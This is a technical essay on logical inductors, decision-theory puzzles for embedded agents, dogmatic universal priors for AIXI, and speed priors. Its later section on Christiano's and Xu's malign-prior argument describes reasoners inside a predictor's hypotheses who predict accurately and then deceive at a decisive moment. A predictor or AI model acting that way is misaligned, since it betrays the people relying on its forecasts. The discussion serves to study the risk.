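If a fast program can list a sequence of decidable sentences, and the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is close to 0.80 for infinitely many $n$, then the fraction of true sentences among those $\varphi_n$ comes close to 0.80 infinitely often. If that fraction converges, it converges to about 0.80.

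The exception is necessary because a forecaster can look badly calibrated without having made a mistake. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a block state that the same distant digit of pi is even, with a different digit for each block. If nobody can predict the digits, 0.50 is the right price for a sentence in a new block. But if the first three blocks are false, the fourth is true and the fifth is false, then 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true and only 9% of the first 11,111 are. A forecaster who always said 0.50 would look badly calibrated at both points. A stronger version of the frequency theorem covers this sequence and shows that a logical inductor's price tends to 0.50 if the digits are unpredictable.

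Forecasters can fake calibration. Someone whose claims at 0.8 come true only 70% of the time could say 0.8 about a few certainties to raise the average. A stronger theorem about bias prevents this. Let a fast program give each sentence a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which may depend continuously on the prices, so that the weights add up to infinity. Write $t_i$ for the truth value of $\varphi_i$, which is 1 or 0. Then the average error

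$$\frac{\sum_{i\le n}w_i\,\big(P_i(\varphi_i)-t_i\big)}{\sum_{i\le n}w_i}$$

comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. So no fast method can select a group of sentences on which the market is permanently too confident by some fixed amount. If the weights are spaced so far apart that a fast program can settle each selected sentence before the next one comes up, the average error always converges to 0.

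### Running time and convergence

Each day, the algorithm needs only finite time and no oracle. But *Logical Induction* gives no bound on the running time, and calls it underspecified because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The running time is certainly enormous. If the firm trades in 20 sentences, the algorithm has about a million combinations of truth values to check. If it tries prices in steps of 0.01, it has about $10^{40}$ possible price lists. The number of sentences also grows as new traders join.

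Useful traders may also join very late, because only the first $n$ traders take part on day $n$. If the list is ordered by program length, a trader whose shortest program is 100 bits long comes after roughly $10^{30}$ others, so it does nothing until about day $10^{30}$. The firm then gives it a weight below $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is its position on the list, so it has to make an enormous profit before it noticeably moves a price.

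A better algorithm could reduce these requirements, but no logical inductor has a computable rate of convergence. Suppose some algorithm could calculate, for every sentence $\varphi$ and every $\varepsilon$, a day after which the price of $\varphi$ must stay above $1-\varepsilon$ if $\varphi$ is provable. We could then decide whether any given sentence is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for an $\varepsilon$ and a day after the calculated one on which the price is $1-\varepsilon$ or lower. If the sentence is provable, the first search succeeds. Otherwise its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no algorithm can decide provability for a theory as strong as Peano arithmetic.

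Anyone who uses such a market must stop running it at some point, as Sterkenburg observed about approximations to Solomonoff induction. Logical inductors partly answer his objection, because their guarantees concern the prices that a computable algorithm posts on day $n$. But those guarantees hold only from some unknown day onward. A logical inductor would still be one if we changed all its prices on finitely many days, for instance by setting every price to 0 on day 23. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the price of "the googolth digit of pi is odd" on any particular day. It requires only that the price converge to 0 or 1, and that the market do well in the long run on sequences of such sentences.

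Garrabrant and his coauthors did not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare its role with that of Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run but which has influenced practical methods that combine the predictions of many programs. The theory doesn't require the polynomial time limit on traders. If traders get less time, for example at most a fixed multiple of $n^2$ steps, the market takes less computation and learns fewer patterns. The theory also doesn't cover how to choose what to think about. An agent would want to use its computing time on the sentences that matter for its decision, but the algorithm assigns probabilities to whatever sentences its traders trade.

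## 2016 to 2019: what logical inductors can do for an agent

An agent has to predict both its surroundings and logical facts like the digits of pi, and then choose an action. Logical inductors can predict outside data and form accurate beliefs about their own prices. Choosing actions has turned out to be much harder, because an agent gets no evidence about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

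### Predicting unknown bits

*Logical Induction* extends the method to outside data by adding symbols $b_1,b_2,\dots$ to the language. Each stands for a statement that the axioms don't mention. A string of bits then corresponds to a sentence, such as "$b_1$ is false, and $b_2$ and $b_3$ are true" for 011. Let $P_\infty(x)$ be the limiting price of the sentence for the string $x$. Limiting prices are coherent, so $P_\infty$ is a proper probability distribution over infinite sequences, and it yields predictions in the same way as $M$.

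These limiting prices dominate the universal prior. For some constant $C>0$ and every string $x$,

$$P_\infty(x)\;\ge\;C\,M(x).$$

Since $M$ dominates every computable source, $P_\infty$ does too, and the bound on prediction error applies to it with a different constant.

The proof assumes that no such $C$ exists and builds traders that profit. One such trader has 1 to spend and buys shares in any string whose price is less than a twentieth of $M(x)$. It can't compute $M$, so it uses the rising lower bounds, which never exceed the true value. If the bits came from $M$, its shares would pay at least 20 times their cost on average. Without dominance, the trader keeps finding such prices, and its average payout eventually reaches 10. An average can't exceed the maximum, so on some sequence of bits the shares pay at least 10. The axioms don't constrain the bits, so that sequence always remains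 a plausible world. The trader gains at least 9 in that world and risks at most 1.

Similar traders can aim for gains of 2, 8, 24, 64 and so on, where the $j$-th gain is $j\,2^j$. A combined trader weights these traders by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. It risks at most 1 in total, but its possible gains have no upper limit, so it exploits the market.

$M$ does not dominate $P_\infty$. Consider the sequences whose $n$-th bit is 0 if the $n$-th program prints 0 and stops, and 1 if it prints 1 and stops. The other bits can be anything. An algorithm can list these requirements by running all the programs, and the requirements never conflict. *Logical Induction* proves that if an algorithm can list a consistent set of sentences, $P_\infty$ gives positive probability to all of them being true together, so it gives positive probability to all these requirements holding together.

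$M$ gives them probability 0. Suppose instead that it gave them a total probability $r>0$. We could then pick finitely many starting strings that cover all of these sequences and to which $M$ gives at most $1.2\,r$ in total. To find a suitable $n$-th bit, we would approximate $M$ from below until it had placed $0.8\,r$ on longer strings that extend the starting strings, then choose the $n$-th bit that has the majority of that probability. If that bit were wrong, at least $0.4\,r$ would lie on sequences that break a requirement. That would leave at most $0.8\,r$ for the sequences that meet every requirement, which is less than $r$. So we could compute every bit of a suitable sequence. This is impossible, because a program could then look up its own bit and print the opposite.

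The same argument explains why conditioning $M$ on more and more axioms of arithmetic is a poor way to form beliefs about mathematics. $M$ gives probability 0 to all the axioms and their consequences being true together, so its conditional probabilities may be unreliable. $P_\infty$ avoids this because it is limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

Both theorems are about prices in the limit of unlimited computation. On any given day, the price of a string may be far from its limit, and no algorithm can determine in general how far. An agent that forecasts the $n$-th bit on day $n$ is a computable predictor, so Putnam's construction still yields a computable sequence that the agent never predicts better than a coin flip would.

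An agent could instead feed observations into the market as they arrive. *Logical Induction* suggests reserving some basic sentences for the pixels of a webcam and others for mathematics, so that one market learns about both. The market would be guaranteed against exploitation by fast traders, but would not be guaranteed to dominate $M$.

### Beliefs about present and future prices

A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them. Suppose $\varphi$ costs 0.75 today, while the sentence "today's price of $\varphi$ is between 0.7 and 0.8" costs 0.6. A trader with access to both prices can buy the second sentence and make a profit once the deductive process has checked the calculation.

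For this reason, the market learns to assign accurate probabilities to statements about its own prices. Suppose a fast program lists a sentence $\varphi_n$ and an interval for each day $n$, and consider the statement that the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ lies in that interval. The price of this statement tends to 1 if the price of $\varphi_n$ is inside the interval by some margin, and to 0 if it is outside by that margin. The margin may shrink towards zero as $n$ grows, but it must stay positive, because a trader's purchases must change continuously with the price. The reflection principle of 2013 required something similar, but the probabilities that satisfied it were uncomputable.

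As $n$ grows, the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ also approaches the market's current expectation of its price on a later day $f(n)$, provided $f(n)$ is easy enough to compute. If a fast trader could foresee a rise from 0.3 to 0.6, it would buy today and push the price up. An ordinary Bayesian's current probability likewise equals its expected probability after new evidence arrives. For a logical inductor, the relation also covers changes in belief that come from further computation.

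A further theorem says, roughly, that

$$P_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi\mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi)>p\big)\;\gtrsim\;p .$$

Suppose a logical inductor assigns a claim a probability of 0.1 today. Conditional on its later probability for the claim being above 0.95, its probability today should be at least about 0.95. It therefore treats its later probabilities as better informed than its current ones. A system that relies on proof has trouble approving even a successor as strong as itself, and logical inductors avoid that obstacle because they learn from a track record. But the theorem covers only the same inductor's later probabilities, not a successor that runs a different algorithm.

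Logical inductors learn to rely on their axioms in a similar way. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the price on day $n$ of "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in $f(n)$ or fewer symbols" tends to 1. An algorithm that presumed every theory consistent until refuted would also achieve this, but a logical inductor can learn to recognize inconsistent theories too. If a fast program lists such theories, the inductor learns to reject the $n$-th one by day $n$, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then. The unrestricted claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent is undecidable, so its price stays strictly between 0 and 1.

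### A sentence about its own price

Beliefs about one's own beliefs can lead to paradox. For each day $n$, Gödel's methods give a sentence $\chi_n$ that is provably equivalent to "the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below 0.8".

If the price on day $n$ is 0.6, then $\chi_n$ is true, and anyone who buys a share gains 0.40. If the price is 0.9, then $\chi_n$ is false, and anyone who sells a share gains 0.90. In both cases, the deductive process can settle the sentence later by computing the price. A trader could therefore exploit the market by repeatedly buying if the price were 0.79 or lower on infinitely many days, or by repeatedly selling if it were 0.81 or higher on infinitely many days. The same holds for any other fixed distance from 0.8, so the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ must tend to 0.8.

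Each $\chi_n$ is still either true or false, because its price is a particular fraction that is either below 0.8 or not. A trader that bought at every price below 0.8 and sold at every other price would always win, but the continuity rule forbids such a sudden switch. The price can therefore settle so close to 0.8 that no fast trader can tell whether it will be above or below 0.8. By the theorem on bias, the fraction of true sentences comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often. The price thus tends to land just below 0.8 about four times out of five, which makes 0.8 a fair price.

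If we replace 0.8 with 1/2, the truth values of these sentences form Putnam's sequence for a forecaster that prices the $n$-th bit on day $n$. The market can't predict these bits, but its prices converge to 1/2. The reflective version of Solomonoff induction also forecasts 1/2, but there the oracle supplies genuine randomness, while here the bits come from a deterministic calculation and merely look random to fast traders.

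Sentences like these also explain why the formula for trust in later prices is only rough. Let $\chi$ be the sentence "the price of $\chi$ on a certain later day will be below 0.5". If that price is 0.5 or more, $\chi$ is false, so today's price for $\chi$ given that condition should be near 0, not 0.5. The exact theorem avoids this exception by replacing the sharp condition "above $p$" with one that takes effect gradually.

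### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

An agent that is part of the world it reasons about can also reason about its own decision. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows how this can go wrong when an agent that wants only money chooses between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill. If the agent already knows that it will take the 5, then taking the 10 has probability 0, and Bayes' rule gives the expected value of taking the 10 as 0 divided by 0. AIXI avoids this because it treats its actions as inputs and does not predict them.

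An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can do worse. Suppose the agent knows its own source code and knows that it receives whichever bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get $x$, and if I take the 10, I get $y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If the search is long enough, the agent finds such a proof and takes the 5.

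Let $S$ be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose $S$ has a proof.
2. The agent searches long enough to find a proof that favours the 5, so it takes the 5.
3. It then gets 5, so the first half of $S$ is true.
4. It does not take the 10. A false statement implies anything, so "if I take the 10, I get 0" is true as well.

The agent's axioms are strong enough to carry out this reasoning, so they prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true". By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves such a statement also proves $S$. So the agent finds a proof of $S$ and takes the 5.

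The prediction that the 10-dollar bill would yield nothing is true only because the agent never takes that bill. Searching longer doesn't help, since the error appears only when the search is long enough. The result depends on the agent taking the 10 by default. If it instead looked for any proof about the two actions and took the better action, its choice would depend on the order in which it found the proofs.

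### Expected values from market prices

A logical inductor seems well suited to this problem because it can be uncertain about what the agent's program will output. Before the agent has decided, the inductor can give "the agent takes the 10" a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so dividing by that probability makes sense.

To get expected values from prices, let $X$ be a quantity between 0 and 1 that some program computes. *Logical Induction* defines its expectation on day $n$ as

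$$E_n(X)=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}P_n\big(X>i/n\big).$$

Suppose that on day 4 the prices of "$X>0$", "$X>1/4$", "$X>1/2$" and "$X>3/4$" are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The expectation is their average, 0.5. Conditional expectations use conditional prices, which are ratios of prices, as in ordinary probability.

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that faces the choice once a day. On day $n$ it takes $A_n$ dollars, either 5 or 10, and its utility is $U_n=A_n/10$. It takes the 5 if

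$$E_n(U_n\mid A_n=5)\;>\;E_n(U_n\mid A_n=10),$$

and the 10 otherwise. The correct values are 0.5 and 1, so it should learn to take the 10. Garrabrant shows that with some logical inductors, it ends up taking the 5 every time.

The failure comes from conditional bets, which traders can build from ordinary shares. Suppose "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" costs 0.06 and $\psi$ costs 0.10, so the conditional price of $\varphi$ given $\psi$ is 0.6. A trader buys one share of "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" and sells 0.6 shares of $\psi$, at no net cost. If $\psi$ is false, nobody owes anything. If $\psi$ is true, the trader gains 0.4 when $\varphi$ is true and loses 0.6 when $\varphi$ is false.

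One trader could start with most of the money in the market and bet that the utility will be 0.5 if the agent takes the 5, and 0 if it takes the 10. No other trader is rich enough to move these prices much. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the 5. The first bet is accurate and the second is void, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

This doesn't violate the logical induction criterion, because nobody can make money from bets that are always void. *Logical Induction* acknowledges the general problem of conditioning on false statements. In 1993, a mathematician could say something sensible about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Once somebody had proved the theorem, its negation implied everything. A logical inductor might have reasonable conditional prices before such a proof is found, but no theorem guarantees it. Nor does any theorem guarantee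 reasonable prices conditional on an action that the agent will not take.

Garrabrant's result shows that a bad logical inductor exists, but not that a typical one behaves this way. When a reader asked whether the rich trader was representative, Sam Eisenstat replied that the dynamics of these markets are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often have to consider the worst case.

Eisenstat also had a repair for this example, which was to require the prices to obey propositional logic every day and to give probability 1 to whatever has already been proved. A short calculation proves "if $A_n=10$, then $U_n=1$". The sentences "$A_n=10$" and "$A_n=10$ and $U_n=1$" then have the same price, so the expected utility of taking the 10 is 1. But the repair doesn't help with the harder decisions that the example stands in for, in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to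 generalize from experience.

The reader suggested adding rich traders to bet that every action has at least a small probability. Eisenstat answered that the troublesome trader would lose no money, since its bets would still be void. The agent instead has to take the neglected action from time to time.

### What forced exploration repairs and breaks

Garrabrant's agent with forced exploration does this by reacting to the market's predictions of its action. If the price of "$A_n=10$" is below a small number $\varepsilon$, it takes the 10. If the price of "$A_n=5$" is below $\varepsilon$, it takes the 5. Otherwise, it compares expected utilities as before. Proof-based agents have a similar safeguard called the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action.

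Suppose the agent would otherwise always take the 5. Then "$A_n=10$" is true exactly when its price is below $\varepsilon$. This is the sentence $\chi_n$ again, with $\varepsilon$ in place of 0.8. The price therefore tends to $\varepsilon$, and the agent takes the 10 on about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of days, which no fast trader can predict. On each of these days the rich trader loses money on its bets about taking the 10, until it can no longer hold the price down and the agent learns that the 10 is better. Garrabrant concludes that the agent converges to taking the 10 on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of days.

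Exploration is dangerous if one of the options is catastrophic, because an agent that explores with $\varepsilon=0.01$ can expect to choose that option about 10 times in 1,000 decisions.

Garrabrant considers another problem more serious. An agent may take an action because it looks best or because the exploration rule forces it to, and the two cases can have different consequences if others predict the agent. Suppose the utility is

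$$U_n=\frac{A_n+100\,P_n(A_n=5)}{1000}.$$

The agent still gets a little more for taking the 10, but it gets far more if the market expects it to take the 5. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle in which a predictor rewards people whom it expects to pass up a small gain. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the utilities are roughly as follows:

| The agent's habit | Price of "$A_n=5$" | Utility of taking the 5 | Utility of taking the 10 |
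|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always takes the 5 | 0.99 | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| Almost always takes the 10 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.011 |

An agent that usually takes the 5 gets about 0.104 a day, and one that usually takes the 10 gets 0.011. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever action the agent takes when it explores. The 10 therefore looks better by 0.005 in each row, and the agent learns to take the 10 and loses the large reward.

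Whether this is a mistake depends on one's decision theory. A causal decision theorist would say the agent should take the 10, because the prediction is already fixed when it chooses. But the agent's formula conditions on its actions, as evidential decision theory recommends, and exploration has removed the correlation that would have favoured the 5. Something similar happens in the prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate the agent. The opponent doesn't anticipate the agent's exploratory defections, so the agent does better by defecting than by cooperating. The agent therefore learns to defect, and the opponent then learns to expect this.

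### Choosing as if one did not know

Garrabrant's other obstacle arises even if the predictor can foresee exploration. On day $n$ somebody flips a fair coin and records the result as a bit $b_n$. The agent sees the bit, but a much more powerful predictor does not. Let $Q_n$ be the predictor's probabilities. The agent's utility is

$$U_n=\frac{A_n+100\,b_n\,Q_n(A_n=5\mid b_n=0)}{1000}.$$

If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward for being the kind of agent that would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0.

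The best policy is to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1. This gives 0.005 in the first case and 0.110 in the second, or 0.0575 on average. But an agent that already knows the bit doesn't follow this policy. If the bit is 0, there is no large reward to win, so it takes the 10. If the bit is 1, nothing it does now can change what it would have done with a 0, so it also takes the 10. It gets 0.010 either way.

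Garrabrant argues that such situations are common. Poker players and people keeping secrets can benefit from acting the same way whatever they know, so that others can't infer it. The problem also makes the agent unstable, because before it sees the bit, it would prefer to commit to the better policy or rewrite its own code to follow that policy.

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory solves the Bayesian version of the problem. The agent picks a whole policy using its prior, as if it had not yet observed anything. A logical inductor has no such prior to return to. Its prices from an earlier day don't reflect the bit, but they also don't reflect anything else the agent has worked out since then. Garrabrant says that universal inductors, an earlier construction meant to supply a suitable prior, don't work for this purpose. Two years later, Demski and Garrabrant still listed both problems as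 open: how to reason about actions that an agent can prove it won't take, and how to combine updateless choice with logical uncertainty.

### A common source for both faults

*Embedded Agency*, which appeared as online posts in 2018 and as a paper in 2019, traces both faults of the universal prior to the fact that an agent is part of its world and therefore smaller than it. Demski and Garrabrant contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can hold every possible game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how each one would respond to his buttons. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She can't store an accurate, detailed model of it, so the true world is not among her hypotheses and realizability fails. She also can't work out everything that her models imply, so she is logically uncertain. She has no complete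 hypotheses, so she can't learn as a Bayesian does, by starting with a large set of them and ruling some out.

The argument is informal, and an agent's small size does not quite establish that realizability fails. A short program can generate an enormous universe, so a small agent might be able to store the true hypothesis but not run it. Realizability would then technically hold, and the whole difficulty would be logical uncertainty. This counts against the literal claim but supports the idea behind it, that realizability and logical uncertainty are hard to separate for a small agent.

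Reflective AIXI, the agent with a reflective oracle, poses a more direct challenge. In a forum discussion, one participant complained that theories of ideal reasoning never seem to apply to the reasoner they recommend. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, and the logical induction algorithm needs more time than the traders it considers. Another participant pointed out that reflective AIXI is an exception, because its hypotheses include worlds that contain agents like itself.

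The first participant agreed and noted that some statements in the online version of *Embedded Agency* must then be false as they stand. According to that version, embedded agents are non-Bayesian and need updates that allow for limited resources and logical uncertainty. Reflective AIXI can be part of the world it predicts, but it updates by Bayes' rule and has no resource limits.

The objection is correct about the wording. An agent can be part of its world without being smaller than it in the relevant sense, and the trouble with Bayesian learning comes from the agent's limited size. The two participants still disagreed about how much this matters. One held that reflective AIXI is as embedded as any agent and differs from real agents only in its resources. The other replied that a theory of rationality for embedded agents should also apply to agents of arbitrarily low power. Reflective AIXI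 can be used to explain why its own design is good, but not to judge whether a real robot is well designed.

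## 2015 to 2020: universal priors that mislead an agent

For a predictor, the choice of universal machine matters little in the long run. If switching machines cuts the weight of some hypotheses to a twentieth, the bound on the predictor's total squared error rises by at most $\tfrac12\ln 20$, or about 1.5. An agent has no such guarantee, because its prior can keep it from ever making the observations that would correct that prior.

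*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out a tension between two standard defences of the theory, that different universal priors converge as data accumulate and that computable approximations to them exist. The convergence theorem applies to the uncomputable priors, so even a predictor that uses a computable approximation can't assume the theorem covers it.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, construct a prior that makes AIXI follow almost any policy one likes. Take a computable policy $\pi$ and AIXI's usual mixture $\xi$. Define an environment $\nu$ that produces percepts with the same probabilities as $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. From the first departure onward, $\nu$ gives a reward of 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

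$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

Every environment keeps a positive weight, so $\xi'$ is still a universal mixture.

In the earlier example with two levers, let $\pi$ be the policy of always pulling the safe lever, which gives a reward of 0.4, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1. The two parts of the mixture have weights 0.5 and 0.05, so $\nu$ has 10/11 of the total weight. Suppose the risky lever is certain to give a reward of 1 in every cycle under $\xi$. Pulling it is worth 0 under $\nu$ and 1 under $\xi$, so its weighted average value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Staying with the safe lever is worth 0.4 under both, so the agent keeps pulling the safe lever.

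More experience doesn't change the 10 to 1 odds, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict exactly the same percepts while the agent follows $\pi$. Leike and Hutter prove that $\pi$'s action is the only optimal one after any history that follows $\pi$, provided that the value of continuing with $\pi$ under $\xi$ is more than $\varepsilon$. The agent can therefore deviate only when it expects almost no reward from continuing with $\pi$.

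Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic AIXI then earns 1/3 per bit on average, less than it would get by flipping a coin. Leaving the mixture $\xi$ out of the class of environments does not help. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives each environment a companion that behaves identically under $\pi$ but leads to hell if the agent deviates from $\pi$, then shifts most of the weight to the companions.

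Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for agents with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. If the possible actions are 0 and 1, the prior's universal machine reads $m$ random bits and uses them to decide whether to flip each action before passing it on. Both actions then lead to the same probabilities for every percept, so all policies are optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

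These machines are contrived, but it is hard to state a rule that excludes them. Requiring short translators to and from some reference machine would not exclude a dogmatic machine whose policy $\pi$ is simple. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, a translator of about 4 bits is enough to run the reference machine's programs on the dogmatic one, and the translator in the other direction, which has to describe $\pi$, is also short. The requirement also leaves open which reference machine to use. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by treating simulation as a random walk from one universal machine to another and looking for a stable distribution, but no such distribution exists.

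### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed in 2007 to measure the intelligence of a policy by its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,V_\nu^\pi ,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the policy's value in environment $\nu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses the same weights as AIXI.

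With different weights, an agent's score can be almost anything. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original measure. They also prove that, for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some universal prior gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. One can also choose a measure that penalizes a particular AIXI, by putting a weight of 0.999 on an environment where its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. That AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

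Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy has this property. If a second policy does better than the first in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. A program can replay that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well everywhere.

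Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which weakens Hutter's earlier claim that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent. Bayesian agents still do well in some narrower classes of environments, such as those where no mistake is permanent, if the agent looks further ahead as time passes.

### Exploration where mistakes are permanent

Adding exploration to the agent removes its dependence on the machine. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp (2013) explores in bursts. In every environment in the class, the gap between its value and the best achievable value, averaged over time, tends to 0. But no agent can guarantee that the gap itself tends to 0 in every environment in this class.

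But the best achievable value depends on the agent's current situation, as it did for the Thompson samplers that Leike and colleagues applied to games. An agent that destroys its only source of reward by exploring still meets the criterion, because no policy could earn any reward after that.

Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions even when it estimates that they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent that doesn't explore may never discover that its fear of hell is unfounded, but one that does will also test fears that are justified. They do not settle what a good criterion of optimality would be.

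### Reasoners inside short programs

A designer could avoid the dogmatic prior by choosing an ordinary universal machine. In 2016, Christiano argued that ordinary machines might mislead their users too. He imagined people who condition the universal prior on the bits from a camera and use the predictions to make valuable decisions. The argument has four premises:

1. Some very short programs compute whole universes with simple laws, and the universal prior doesn't penalize a program for running a long time.
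2. Life evolves in some of these universes, and reasoners with goals come to control much of their surroundings.
3. These reasoners can work out that their physics is a short program, and in what circumstances people elsewhere would use a universal prior for important decisions. They can then arrange parts of their universe that a program could easily read out as a string of bits.
4. A program that computes their universe and reads out those bits is shorter than the honest hypothesis, which computes our physics and locates our camera.

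If all four are true, the reasoners can supply accurate predictions until a decision they care about comes up, and then supply a false one. Up to that moment both programs fit the data perfectly, so the data don't change the odds between them. If the reasoners' program is 20 bits shorter, the odds in its favour are about a million to one. The bound on prediction error still holds, but it limits only the number of errors, and a single error at the right moment might be enough to change the decision.

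Mark Xu restated the argument in 2020 in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* and gave rough estimates for its fourth premise. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and its patterns can become very complex. In the most compact programming language that Xu considers, the game takes 6 bytes to write. Xu allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at regular intervals. The total is 16 bytes, though Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 reasonable. The honest hypothesis has much more to specify, because the observations that precede an important decision would contain at least a million bytes of information.

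The reasoners can also concentrate on the cases that matter to them. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use a machine on which the reasoners' own universe has a short program, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If these guesses are right, the reasoners could make their predictions $10^9$ to $10^{12}$ times more probable in those cases by ignoring all others, a gain of 30 to 40 bits. Nobody has turned the argument into a theorem.

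### Disputes over the description lengths

One critic argued that the reasoners could not know how to send their message. A Turing machine has separate rules for computing the universe and for writing its output, and the reasoners cannot learn the output rules from anything inside their universe. With 80 such rules and three options for each, there are $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about $10^{38}$, and the reasoners have no reason to prefer any of them.

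Christiano answered that an honest program also needs a very unusual output rule to read our particular camera. For illustration, he supposed that a fraction $2^{-1000}$ of output rules would read the camera, while a fraction $2^{-600}$ would read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. The reasoners would then have a 400-bit advantage, even though almost every output rule would miss their message. They could also write the message in many places at once.

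Other participants argued that if it helps to concentrate on important uses of the universal prior, a competitor to the reasoners' program could do so directly, without simulating anyone. Christiano thinks it unlikely that "an important prediction" takes fewer bits to define than some part of a universe that its inhabitants can control, but he accepts that it might. The dispute depends on constants that nobody has calculated, which seems to be the argument's weakest point.

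A simpler objection is that a program that predicts well and later deceives must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that the deception follows from the goals of reasoners who evolved inside the program, so it needs no separate instruction and adds nothing to the program's length.

The reasoners and their targets also depend on each other. To learn how our predictor will be used, the reasoners must simulate our world, including a predictor whose hypotheses include their own universe. They live inside a program, so they can only approximate the universal prior. Their approximation contains reasoners who use an even coarser approximation, and so on. One critic asked whether this series settles into any definite behaviour before the errors become too large. Xu also considers what happens if everyone distrusts the universal prior and stops using it. Nobody then gains by influencing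 it, unless some civilization never sees the danger.

The debate has continued. In a November 2024 post listed in *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong index, David Matolcsi calls Christiano's argument a special case of a simpler one. In April 2025, Wyeth explained in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* why he now took Christiano's argument more seriously. Anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of our universe, but the universal prior doesn't favour hypotheses in which some computer is making the predictions. Wyeth thinks this omission could give the reasoners a way to influence the predictions, though he still has many doubts about whether the argument works.

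### Charging for running time

The first premise relies on the prior not penalizing computation, so an obvious remedy is to add a penalty. Schmidhuber (2002) had already proposed a speed prior for a different reason. The universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and he thought this conflicted with our intuitive notion of simplicity.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study his prior and a variant of their own,

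$$S(x)=\sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)} ,$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Each doubling of the running time costs as much as one extra bit of length.

Suppose the honest program has 1,000 bits and needs $2^{40}$ steps, while the program with the reasoners has 900 bits and needs $2^{200}$. The universal prior gives the reasoners' program $2^{100}$ times the weight of the honest one. Under the speed prior, the two programs count as 1,040 and 1,100 bits, so the honest one has $2^{60}$ times the weight. This result depends on the honest program being fast. If it also has to compute a universe from the beginning, the speed prior greatly reduces its weight too.

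The charge makes prediction worse. Take a deterministic sequence whose shortest program has 100 bits and prints the first $n$ bits in $n^2$ steps. Ignoring constants, the universal prior leads to at most $2\cdot100\ln2$ errors, or about 139, however long the sequence is. For the speed prior, the bound is

$$2\,(100\ln 2+2\ln n),$$

which is about 194 after a million bits and keeps growing with the logarithm of $n$. The guarantee also requires a source whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate, up to a constant factor, in polynomial time. For slower sources there is no guarantee at all.

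Schmidhuber's original prior is roughly the same sum with $2^{-2\ell(p)}$ in place of $2^{-\ell(p)}$. This makes it easier to compute but weakens what Filan and colleagues can prove about random data. A fair coin produces each string of $n$ bits with probability $2^{-n}$, but their lower bound on the string's probability under Schmidhuber's prior is only about $4^{-n}$. The resulting upper bound on the predictor's loss is useless because it grows in proportion to $n$.

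| | Schmidhuber's prior | Variant of Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Time to approximate the probability of an $n$-bit string | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
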